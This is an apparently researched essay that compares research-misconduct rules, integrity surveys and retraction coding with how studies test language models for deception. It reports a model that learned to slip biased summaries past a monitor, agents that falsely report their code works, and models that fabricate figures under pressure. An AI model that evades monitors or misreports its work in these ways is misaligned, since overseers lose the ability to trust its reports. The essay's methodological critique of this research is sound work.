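A model can assert something it represents as false without trying to achieve anything by it. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be acting by instinct, like the opossum, or trying to influence what its owner believes, like the poker player. One way to find out is to see whether it gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

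They apply the same caution to an experiment in which training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write more critical summaries of the disfavoured applicants, which got past the monitor. From the summaries alone, we cannot tell whether it was planning to conceal the bias or had just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

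When an agent falsely reports success, one useful question is whether its false statements all make the work look better. As with researchers, one-sided checking can produce that pattern innocently. An agent that wrongly thinks its code has failed will usually keep working and discover the mistake, whereas one that wrongly thinks its code works will stop and report success.

Removing the incentive is a better test. The investigator can replace "I need every test to pass by five o'clock" with a request that says failures are expected at this stage and asks for a list of them. If the false reports disappear while the code and the test results stay the same, the demand for success probably contributed. The investigator can also copy the test with the sceptical dog owner by having the user announce that a colleague will rerun everything, so that a false report would gain the agent little. If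 the false reports continue at the same rate, habit is a more likely explanation than strategy.

A false answer that looks motivated by an incentive to deceive may instead result from an instruction in the prompt. Smith and colleagues discuss an early version of a dataset in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims to be making a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's goal. A model that meant to fool the user would not have revealed this. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was reconciling its training to refuse with the instruction to answer in one letter.

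### Deception without an incentive in the prompt

Wu and colleagues looked for deception using prompts that give the model no motive to deceive. Each question lists facts of the form "A can contact B" and asks whether one named person can reach another through the chain. In the basic design, the answer is yes for half the questions, where the chain is complete, and no for the rest, where one link is missing. They varied the number of people from 3 to 80 and put 1,000 questions of each type and length to 16 models.

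Wu and colleagues computed two scores. The "deceptive intention" score compares a model's accuracy on complete and broken chains, and is zero if the two are equal. A positive score means that the model tends to supply missing links, and a negative one that it tends to overlook real ones. The "deceptive behaviour" score is the probability that the model gets a question about a broken chain wrong but a follow-up question about a shorter stretch of the same chain right, which they interpret as the model contradicting its own belief. They also asked every question in a reversed form, to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no".

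For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. With ten people, the behaviour score was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.28 for GPT-4o and zero for o4-mini. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone. A systematic hallucination could produce a high intention score, and a model could get a high behaviour score because it finds the long question too hard and guesses. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

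However, a model with no hidden goal could produce the same combination if it has a fixed way of guessing when a problem is too hard. Suppose a model loses track of long chains and, whenever it does, guesses 90% of the time that the connection exists. It will be right on 90% of the complete chains and 10% of the broken ones, which gives a high intention score. If it can follow the shorter chains perfectly, its behaviour score will be 0.9. Reversing the question does not help, because the model defaults to assuming that the chain is complete, not to answering "yes".

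One of Wu and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a connection existed. The intention score moved towards inventing links, as expected of models that tend to agree with users, but the behaviour score hardly changed and depended mainly on the length of the chain. The study is good evidence that models lean towards one kind of answer on hard questions and contradict those answers on easier ones, but it is much weaker evidence of deception.

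### Counting every deviation under pressure as falsification

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a longer working relationship. One model, the performer, carried out 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up company, from market analysis to a launch plan. A second model supervised it and could demand up to three attempts at each task. About half the time, the software introduced an event that raised the stakes, such as investors threatening to withdraw unless they received a report within two weeks. Afterwards, a third model, GPT-5, read the entire history and marked each exchange as deceptive or not.

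The auditor marked 21% of Claude Sonnet 4's exchanges as deceptive and 79% of DeepSeek V3-0324's, the lowest and highest rates among 11 models run 20 times each. For most models, the main type of deception was falsification, which included invented facts and data that contradicted the company's files. In one case, Qwen3 attributed 33% of customer losses to one cause and cited a company document that did not contain that figure.

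That result is certainly invented, but it could be an ordinary hallucination. To address this, Xu and colleagues instruct the auditor to mark deception only where there is a "plausible intent to mislead for advantage". They judge "any deviation related to that conflict" to be strategic falsification rather than hallucination because the events reward deception. This assumes what the study needs to establish. Nearly every false statement in a consulting report makes the report look more complete, whatever its cause.

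Pressure can also make a task harder. An event may remove data, add contradictory demands or lengthen the input, and any of these could cause more honest mistakes. Models that needed more attempts had higher deception rates, and Xu and colleagues suggest that needing more attempts often reflects weaker ability. They see this as a reason models resort to deception, but weaker models also make more mistakes.

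Xu and colleagues considered a version without the events but rejected it as a baseline, because wanting to satisfy the supervisor would still give the performer an incentive. That is a fair point, but an experimenter can learn from reducing an incentive without eliminating it. Xu and colleagues did reduce it in some conditions by varying the severity of the same events. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 21% under low pressure to 48% under critical pressure, a difference well beyond the statistical error. GPT-4o's rose from 46% to 65% and then fell to 51%, but the errors were so large that the whole pattern could be chance.

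Even the result for DeepSeek V3.1 has a flaw, because the auditor, GPT-5, could read the event. An auditor who knows that a company faces collapse may see a motive in an error that would otherwise look innocent. Xu and colleagues report substantial agreement between the auditor and three human experts on 155 exchanges (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests that people and GPT-5 apply the labels similarly, but both could be wrong about the cause. A better design would hide the event from the auditor, ask it only whether each statement contradicts the files, and compare the rates afterwards. It could also include a supervisor who rewards the performer for admitting gaps in the data.

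The auditor distinguished some cases sensibly. It did not flag a small arithmetic error, but it marked as falsification a figure that was ten times too high and came with a false formula to justify it. The formula makes it less likely that the error was accidental, though a model can get a number wrong by accident and then invent a justification for it.

### Do these tests read a human mind into the model?

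Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such stories without asking how often similar combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Researchers in the field had also lacked control conditions and never specified what would count as language.

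Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in studies of AI deception, and ask for controls, clearer theories and fewer unwarranted descriptions of models in mental terms. They accept that models might scheme, and want better evidence because the risk is serious. Their criticism applies especially to incident reports, since a report of one striking exchange is an anecdote. MASK's secret agent test is also uncomfortably similar to the Nim study, because the prompt supplies the model's role and most of the story.

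One reply is that "knew" can describe behaviour. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, if it answers related questions consistently. Hollinsworth and colleagues define it by the evidence in the context, the effect of removing a pressure, or the model's training. Neither definition requires consciousness or an inner voice. In the bridge example, the finding would be that the model gives 1932 in 19 out of 20 neutral runs, but 1923 in 18 out of 20 runs when the earlier date would make the museum eligible. Someone who denies that models have beliefs can still check and accept that finding.

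This reply meets the request for controls, because the neutral runs are a control condition. It answers the complaint about language less well, because readers will take "the model knew" to mean more than a pattern in 40 runs. A record that uses the phrase should therefore describe the pattern beside it.

Smith and colleagues regard known falsehoods as a promising target because these are easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception, but they think that most of the same ambiguities apply. For example, researchers can train a model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appears. The model might represent the answer as false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Simply comparing its answers with and without the trigger would not distinguish these cases. An investigator would have to ask related questions while the trigger is present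 and see whether the answers fit the false statement or contradict it. But a model that lies consistently would appear to believe the false statement, and Smith and colleagues warn that interrogation is least reliable in that situation.

Role-play is also hard to classify under a behavioural definition, because a model playing a character says things that contradict what it would say out of character. When a user asks for a story about a dishonest banker, an investigator can easily exclude the banker's lies by checking that the user asked for fiction and could recognise the reply as fiction. This check is much harder to apply when a company's system prompt gives a sales assistant a persona that conceals a product's faults, because the customer has not seen the prompt.

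## Carelessness, and who is responsible for it

A laboratory head who publishes a year of an assistant's freezer readings unchecked may be reckless under US rules, but only if the head knew of a risk that the assistant had made some up. If the head never considered that possibility, this is ordinary negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. US rules do not count negligence as misconduct, although the paper misleads its readers just as badly.

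Defining recklessness as ignoring a known risk can favour people who pay little attention. If Christian Kreipke had never noticed how disorganised his laboratory was, Judge Sickendick would have had less reason to find him reckless.

The US definition used to be wider. Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a bioethicist at the University of Michigan, recounts in *The need for prospective integrity standards for the use of generative AI* that the Public Health Service's 1989 rules also covered "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept. Later federal definitions dropped that category.

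### Gross negligence in other countries

Denmark sets a lower threshold for misconduct than the United States does. The Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science's *Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2026) quotes the country's statute, which defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism "committed wilfully or with gross negligence". In law, gross negligence usually means a serious failure of care, and does not always require proof that the person knew of the risk. The laboratory head who never looked at a year of readings might therefore be guilty of misconduct in Denmark but not in the United States.

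Danish law also has a category for lesser breaches, called questionable research practices, which it defines as violations of generally accepted standards, including those in the code. According to the same agency's page *The Danish Board on Research Misconduct*, a national board chaired by a high court judge decides misconduct cases, while research institutions handle questionable practices. The board reports annually on both, using the institutions' figures for the lesser breaches, so the national record can include careless conduct that no one has called misconduct.

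The 2018 Dutch national code separates misconduct, questionable research practices and minor shortcomings into three levels, according to KNAW, the Dutch academy of sciences. Under the code, investigators should weigh whether a breach was intentional, grossly negligent, or due to carelessness or ignorance. The code also gives institutions duties of care, which make them responsible for a working environment that supports good research. NWO-I, the Dutch organisation of national research institutes, expects a new code in 2026, and Cursor's *New code of conduct for researchers* reports that the draft advises caution with AI.

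The German Research Foundation, Germany's main research funder, also treats grossly negligent false statements as misconduct. Australia's 2018 code goes further. Under it, a breach can be misconduct if it was intentional, reckless or merely negligent, but only if it was also serious, which excludes small slips.

ALLEA, the federation of European academies, publishes a code that many European institutions follow. Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues note in *Questionable Research Practices* (2026) that the code lists examples of "unacceptable" practices without defining them exactly. Institutions may punish the most serious of these practices, and should at least try to prevent the rest through training and supervision. The code leaves institutions to decide which practices count as most serious.

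### How common each kind of conduct is

Misconduct offices see only the cases that someone reports, so most estimates come from anonymous surveys. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. A polling company emailed invitations to 63,778 addresses, and 6,813 researchers completed the questionnaire. The response rate was 21% at the eight institutions that supported the survey. The team could not calculate a reliable rate for the other 14, because it had collected those addresses from public sources and did not know how many belonged to eligible researchers.

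An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data or results in the previous three years, 4.2% had falsified them, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two. For these questions the survey used randomised response, which hides what any individual admits. In one common version, each person privately rolls a die, says yes on a one and no on a six whatever the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. If nobody had fabricated anything, about 16.7% would say yes. If 19.5% say yes, dividing the extra 2.8 points by the two thirds who answered honestly gives a true rate of about 4%.

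The technique encourages honesty but magnifies mistakes. In the die version, if one person in a hundred says yes by misunderstanding the instructions, the estimate rises by 1.5 points. The Dutch figures may reflect such mistakes. They imply that only about 0.2% of respondents had both fabricated and falsified data, roughly what chance would produce if the two acts were unrelated. But people who invent data are presumably more likely than others to alter data too. The margins of error are wide, however, so the small overlap may mean nothing.

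A 2018 Norwegian survey produced a far lower figure. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports that 0.2% to 0.3% of respondents admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Differences in survey method may explain part of the gap. Gopalakrishna and colleagues knew of only one comparable study using randomised response, which had 140 participants and estimated falsification at 4.5%.

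Questionable practices are much more common in every survey. The Dutch respondents rated how often they had engaged in 11 such practices, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and 51.3% gave at least one of them a 5 or higher. The most common were leaving valid negative results unpublished (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%). Inadequate note-keeping, at 14.5%, makes it harder for researchers or their institution to prove later whether an error was honest.

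Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, asked researchers in Denmark and four other countries about their recent publications. Nine in ten had used at least one questionable practice, but on average each practice was about a third as frequent as the share of researchers admitting to it would suggest. If 60% of researchers have used a practice, each in one paper out of ten, it affects only 6% of papers.

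The most recent data come from *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026), a survey of researchers in Portugal conducted between November 2023 and February 2024. About 91% admitted to at least one of 12 practices, and the average was 4.3. Researchers who considered the practices less serious admitted to more of them.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Fabrication or falsification | Questionable practices |
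|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2020 | 6,813 | 21% at eight institutions | 8.3% in three years | 51% often engaged in at least one of 11 |
| Norway, 2018 | 7,291 | 23% | 0.2–0.3%, also covering plagiarism | About 40% admitted at least one of nine |
| Denmark, 2018 | 3,402 | 22% | Not covered | About 90% admitted at least one of nine |
| Austria, Croatia, UK and US, 2018 | 1,307 | 4% | Not covered | About 90% admitted at least one of nine |
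| Portugal, 2023–24 | 1,573 | 17% | Not covered | About 91% admitted at least one of 12 |

The surveys use different lists and cut-offs, so the last column cannot be used to rank the countries. It also doesn't measure carelessness alone. The Portuguese list, for example, includes both failing to search the literature thoroughly, which is usually careless, and withholding findings that contradict one's own theories, which is deliberate.

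### Whether to widen the definition of misconduct

The main argument for a wider definition is that false data do the same damage whatever the author's state of mind. Spector-Bagdady points out that Thereza Imanishi-Kari's exoneration did not help the junior researcher who had spent a year trying to replicate the work, or the scientists who had built on erroneous data. The authors gained prestige from a paper in *Cell* while its errors harmed other people. A negligence standard would give researchers a reason to check their work before publishing, and it would remove the advantage of not looking for errors.

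Supporters also argue that questionable practices may do more total damage than fabrication because they are so common. Fanelli and colleagues doubt that frequency is a good guide to harm. They pooled 20 surveys and found that researchers most often admitted to leaving out information, such as citations or analyses. Many of the most common practices are ambiguous or have arbitrary boundaries. Dropping an outlier may be wrong in one study and correct in another, and colleagues can reasonably disagree about how much work justifies authorship.

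The survey figures support keeping the definition of misconduct narrow. If half of all researchers often do something questionable, an office with power over all of it could pursue only a few of them, and would have to choose them on grounds that have little to do with fault. Many would be beginners, since Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that doctoral candidates and junior researchers were more likely to engage often in questionable practices. They suggest that inexperience and poor supervision may be partly to blame, and warn that newcomers may hide errors in a workplace where nobody can discuss mistakes openly. Treating every careless error as misconduct would give them more reason to hide errors.

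The Danish system answers much of this objection. It reserves the word misconduct for deliberate or grossly negligent fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but still requires institutions to examine and count lesser breaches. There is even less reason to leave carelessness out of incident databases, because an entry about a model does not end anyone's career.

### Unintentional fabrication with generative AI

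Spector-Bagdady argues that generative AI weakens rules based on intent in two ways. Researchers will more often publish invented data or references without meaning to, because the tools produce them unprompted. Deliberate fabrication will also become harder to prove, because the tools can produce convincing false evidence. In one demonstration she cites, researchers had GPT-4 invent a dataset that favoured one eye operation over another, and experts found it "seemingly authentic".

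She proposes setting requirements in advance and enforcing them whether or not anything false results. US rules on human research already work this way. A doctor who enrols patients in a study without the required consent has broken the rules even if nobody is hurt. Similarly, if accepted practice is to disclose that AI generated a figure, failing to do so would itself warrant a response. The institution would need to show only that the researcher used AI to generate the figure and did not disclose it.

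Failure to disclose AI use is easier to prove than recklessness, but it is a different fault. A researcher can disclose the tool and still publish an invented reference, so a disclosure rule needs to be paired with a duty to check the output. Undisclosed use can also be hard to prove, because AI detectors provide little evidence. A disclosure rule is most useful where software logs its use automatically.

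NIH and ORI staff moved some way in this direction, perhaps by accident, in a May 2026 post. They warned that researchers may commit misconduct when they "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly use AI tools" in ways that depart from accepted practice. This wording applies the state of mind to using the tool rather than to the fabrication or falsification. That matters because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot does so intentionally, including people who have no idea that its references are false. The regulation takes precedence over the post, so an institution would still have to show at least indifference to a known risk. But the staff also told researchers to confirm that their information is accurate, and someone who has read the post will find it harder to claim ignorance of that risk.

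### Why training can reward guessing

A language model can also present a guess as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how developers train and test models.

Kalai and colleagues show that in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any model can be used to classify statements by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. Under their assumptions, the model's error rate in generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the other 364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory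 predicts errors on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage.

Such errors are not inevitable, since a model could say "I don't know". The paper's second argument explains why later training often fails to teach this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. Its expected score is 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing is better. If each wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score of the guess becomes

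0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

and abstaining is much better. With this penalty, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes *t* the break-even point. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula yields 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. They propose that test-makers state the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

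This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the second part is indirect. The paper analyses scoring rules but does not train otherwise identical models under different rules and compare their hallucination rates. A penalty also helps only if the model can distinguish a 10% chance of being right from a 90% one. The argument fits ordinary factual questions better than an agent's false claim to have run tests, because the agent could check the tool log instead of guessing.

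### Carelessness as a property of answers

A model owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot be negligent in the legal sense. But like a careless researcher, it can state something as fact on poor grounds. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, which shows that it was guessing despite the instruction.

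An investigator could record such an answer as an unsupported guess without judging the model's awareness. Classifying it as the counterpart of recklessness would require more evidence, for example that the model outputs a 10% chance of being right when asked, but its report gives the same answer without qualification. Even then, the estimate may come from a different calculation than the one that produced the answer.

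A single wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness under any standard. A model that follows an instruction to answer only when it is more than 75% sure may still get up to a quarter of its answers wrong. If it gets 40 out of 100 wrong, it is not following the instruction. Carelessness in a model therefore shows mostly in its error rates, and the people who choose, measure or ignore those rates can be responsible for them.

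### The developer

US institutions investigating a false paper must consider whether other researchers were responsible and must write a separate investigation report for each respondent, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance for Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2026). The same approach suits AI incidents, because a developer, a deployer (the organisation that offers the model to its customers or staff) and a user may each have been careless in a different way.

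Developers know that their models make false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so staff at a leading developer have understood since at least September 2025 how common scoring methods can encourage confident guessing. But if this general knowledge were enough for recklessness, every false output would count as reckless, and the label would no longer distinguish one incident from another.

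A useful finding has to concern a particular risk and what the developer did about it. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model invents one in 20 legal citations when it cannot search a database. The developer might make the model refuse such requests, or publish the figure. If it advertises the model for legal research without disclosing the problem, it has disregarded a known risk. If it never ran the tests, it may only have been negligent. As with the laboratory head, judging developers only on known risks would be more lenient to those that never tested, so the record should also state whether anyone tested for the problem.

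Competition makes it harder for a developer to train for caution. Kalai and colleagues point out that on most current tests, a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise similar one that always guesses. The people who run those tests therefore share some responsibility for the incentive to guess, though a developer can still train for caution and accept a lower score.

### The deployer

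In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the deployer had not ensured that its chatbot was accurate. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but did not get it.

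Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from it or from a static page. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

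Rivers reached this decision without finding out why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of the system. The exchange was nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have given a prewritten answer that someone had failed to update. For incident records, the case shows that responsibility can be clear even when the cause is unknown.

The decision gives less guidance on what reasonable care would involve. The airline did not describe any testing, so Rivers had no safeguards to assess. A deployer that had checked its chatbot's answers against its published policies every week, but missed one error, might have had a better defence.

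Air Canada also disputed the amount of the claim but supplied no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped its case. This is reasonable because the airline was best placed to provide the figure. If a deployer withholds its logs, it could face a similar inference that they would not help show it took care.

### The user

Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Courts expect much more of lawyers. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a series of US cases in which lawyers filed documents containing material that AI tools had invented. In April 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit said in *United States v. Farris* that lawyers have an ethical obligation to verify their citations whatever tools they use.

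In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that filing a brief "riddled with fabricated quotations and assertions" is an abuse of the judicial process that courts can punish. It thought lawyers had no excuse for not knowing about hallucinations, given the news stories, training courses and earlier judicial warnings. That is closer to a negligence standard than to the US research rule, because it depends on what a lawyer should have known. The court also criticised the lawyer for giving misleading and evasive answers when it asked about the errors, which is a separate and deliberate fault.

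The Fifth Circuit observed that the problem is now often false quotations attributed to real cases. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss these, so a reasonable check now includes reading the cited passage.

A sanction can also affect later cases. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned T. Michael Morgan of the firm Morgan & Morgan over motions that cited eight nonexistent cases. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to let Morgan appear in another case, partly because he had not shown he had learned from the mistake. The false citations had come from the firm's in-house AI platform, so the firm was the deployer as well as the lawyer's employer. A record that listed only the lawyer as responsible would leave out whoever decided to give staff a tool that could invent cases.

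These cases suggest that a user's responsibility depends on their role, whether they had been warned, and how easily they could check the statement. A lawyer has a professional duty to the court, has had years of warnings, and can look up a case in minutes. A grieving customer has no such duty and can reasonably expect an airline to state its own refund policy correctly.

The museum's staff were responsible for submitting the hypothetical grant application, and they could have checked the bridge's opening date in their own archive. If a company had sold them the chatbot as a grant-writing service, that company could have made the software flag any date that decides eligibility. The developer might have known from its tests that the model gives earlier dates when there is an incentive to do so. A finding against one of them would not clear the others, and none of these findings would show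 whether the model represented 1923 as false.

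## How retraction databases record reasons

Retraction database staff have to describe thousands of withdrawn papers without investigating any of them. The best-known database began at Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired it in 2023 and made the data public. Retractions can be hard to find. Retraction Watch's *Building The Database* (2023) describes "stealth retractions", in which a journal removes an article from its website or table of contents without publishing a notice. The staff depend on readers to report these.

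### What the codes record

Retraction Watch staff give each entry one or more reasons from a fixed list. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) counted 111 reasons on this list. Five of them concern false or doubtful data. Most entries have several reasons, listed alphabetically by default, so the order does not show which mattered most.

| Code | Definition | What a reader can conclude |
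|---|---|---|
| Concerns/Issues about Data | Any question, controversy or dispute about the data | Someone has raised a doubt |
| Error in Data | One or more errors in the data | Something in the data is wrong |
| Unreliable Data | Any of the data is unreliable | Readers should not rely on the data, for whatever reason |
| Manipulation of Data | Manipulation of any data | Someone altered the data, with no stated aim |
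| Falsification/Fabrication of Data | Falsification or fabrication of any data "in order to mislead" | Someone altered or invented data to deceive |

Similar codes exist for images and results. The definitions of these codes do not mention good faith, so "Error" does not imply an honest mistake. If a journal retracted a paper because its freezer reading of −80 °C was incorrect, a coder could enter Error in Data without deciding whether the assistant had misread the display or changed the number.

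Retraction Watch also has separate codes for investigations by the journal or publisher, by an institution an author listed as an affiliation, by ORI, and by any other third party. The code "Misconduct by Author" means that a journal, publisher, company, institution, government agency or author has stated that an author committed misconduct. The code for official misconduct investigations is less informative because it covers allegations "founded or unfounded" as well as findings, so an entry could have this code even if a university had cleared the researcher.

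Some codes describe the notice itself. "Notice – Limited or No Information" marks a notice that explains little or nothing. "Euphemisms for Misconduct" marks a notice that does not give misconduct as the reason, although a journal, institution, agency or author has explicitly said there was misconduct. Coders can apply this code only if they have information from outside the notice.

Retraction Watch records invented references under concerns about referencing, together with ordinary disputes about citations. Maxim Topaz's team wants a separate category for them, but none exists yet. Another Retraction Watch code covers computer-generated content, and since February 2025 its definition has included generative AI as well as older programs that produce random text. A paper with both codes might have references that a chatbot invented, or it might equally have text written by a chatbot and an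 unrelated dispute about citations.

### Coding one retraction

Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, describe an article retracted from *Biochemical and Biophysical Research Communications*. The retraction notice attributed the article's results to experiments with "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis". Harvard University investigated the article and reported to ORI that "many instances of data fabrication and falsification were found". The coding below applies Retraction Watch's current definitions to both statements, and the database's own entry may differ.

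A coder who has only the notice would enter Error in Methods and Error in Analyses, and could reasonably add Unreliable Results and/or Conclusions. The quoted words do not identify who found the flaws, so they do not support any of the investigation codes.

Harvard's statement adds "Misconduct – Official Investigation/Finding", and "Investigation by Company/Institution" if an author listed Harvard as an affiliation. It does not add "Investigation by ORI", because a university can report a case to ORI without ORI doing its own investigation.

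Falsification/Fabrication of Data matches the words Harvard used, but its definition also requires an aim to mislead, which is missing from the quoted finding. A strict coder would have to look for that aim in the full report or fall back on Manipulation of Data, which poorly describes data that someone made up. Misconduct by Author is similarly hard to apply, because Harvard does not say in that sentence who fabricated the data, and it could have been a technician who was not an author.

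The reason "Euphemisms for Misconduct" probably applies too, if Harvard's report called the fabrication misconduct. The name is unfortunate because it suggests that the notice's writer knew about the misconduct and chose softer words. Fang and colleagues point out that journals often publish notices before an investigation has finished, and that ORI investigations between 2001 and 2010 averaged more than 20 months. Authors also write many of the notices, and an innocent co-author may not know what a colleague did.

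The finished entry would list both errors and fabrication. This fairly summarizes the two documents, but a researcher searching for either error codes or fraud would find the entry.

### The requirement of an aim to mislead

The database's definition of fabrication and falsification is narrower than the US rule because it includes the words "in order to mislead", while the US rule requires only an intent to carry out the act. The database's code would therefore not cover the assistant who writes −80 just to keep the log tidy.

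Reckless cases fit even less well. The finding in the Kreipke case was recklessness, so a coder who followed the definition could enter Misconduct by Author for the affected papers, but not Falsification/Fabrication of Image.

If coders follow the definition strictly, the database will contain fewer cases of fabrication and falsification than US offices would recognise. If they follow the notice's wording, some entries will attribute an aim that nobody has established. Either way, researchers cannot treat the number of fabrication codes as the number of official findings.

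Retraction Watch removed intent from another code in December 2025, when it changed "Fake Peer Review" to "Compromised Peer Review" and deleted "intentional" from the definition, according to its log of revisions. It also warns users in its definition of bias not to infer that anyone acted intentionally. The fabrication codes would benefit from the same change, with any finding about state of mind recorded separately.

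### What share of retractions is due to misconduct

Estimates of the share of retractions due to error vary widely. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, cite three studies of biomedical papers that put it at about 62%, 40% and 20%. The studies covered different years and also classified the retraction notices differently.

The lowest of those figures comes from Fang and colleagues, who examined all 2,047 articles that the biomedical index PubMed listed as retracted on May 3, 2012. They checked the retraction notices against ORI reports, news stories, Retraction Watch and other public records, and attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error.

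A few weeks later, Grieneisen and Zhang (2012) reached a very different conclusion in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, finding that 20% of the retraction notices that gave a reason alleged research misconduct. They searched 42 databases and websites across all fields, found 4,449 retracted articles and obtained the notices for 4,232, of which 3,631 gave a reason. They took the notices "at face value" without checking them independently. Mole, in *Do Innocent Errors Cause Most Retractions?*, reported that Fang called this a "methodological weakness".

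| | Fang and colleagues | Grieneisen and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,047 articles, biomedical and life sciences | 4,449 articles, all fields |
| Evidence | Notices and outside records | Notices |
| Fraud or research misconduct | 43.4%, including suspected fraud | 20%, including missing ethics approval |
| Plagiarism, duplication and similar | 24.0% | 47%, including authorship and copyright disputes |
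| Error or doubtful data | 21.3%, error only | 42%, including alleged fraud |

Much of the disagreement is about what to call misconduct. Fang and colleagues' 67.4% includes plagiarism and duplicate publication, in which authors publish the same work twice. Grieneisen and Zhang counted these separately as publishing misconduct. Their two misconduct categories combined would total at most 67%, because some notices belonged to both. Under the US definition, which covers plagiarism but does not mention duplicate publication, Fang and colleagues' total would be 53.2%.

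Checking outside sources explains at most a third of the remaining gap between 43.4% for fraud and 20% for research misconduct. Fang and colleagues changed the apparent cause of 158 retractions, or 7.7% of their sample, after consulting those sources. Even if every change had been to fraud, the fraud share based on the notices alone would have been about 36%.

The rest must come from the samples and the categories. Grieneisen and Zhang included engineering, physics and the social sciences. Publisher errors made up 9% of the retractions they counted, including 49 articles from an issue that a publisher accidentally published under another journal's name. They also put vague phrases such as "data irregularities" in an "other" category. Fang and colleagues had a category for suspected fraud, which made up 9% of retractions, according to American Medical News (2012).

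A few prolific offenders also have a large effect on the figures. In Grieneisen and Zhang's data, 13 people accounted for 391 of the 725 retractions for alleged research misconduct. Without those papers, alleged research misconduct would account for about 10% of all retractions instead of 20%. Counting papers therefore measures something different from counting people, and anyone running an incident database has to make a similar choice when one faulty model produces hundreds of reports.

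These percentages don't measure how common misconduct is in science. Fang and colleagues list papers that stayed in the literature despite evidence of fraud. In Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013), Fang agreed that retractions reflect misconduct imperfectly but argued that the details of each one are still useful. For finding out why journals retracted these papers, his team's method is better, because a notice may leave out the most important fact. But the method works best where an office such as ORI publishes its findings, so it will detect more hidden fraud in some countries and fields than in others.

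### How grouping the codes changes the result

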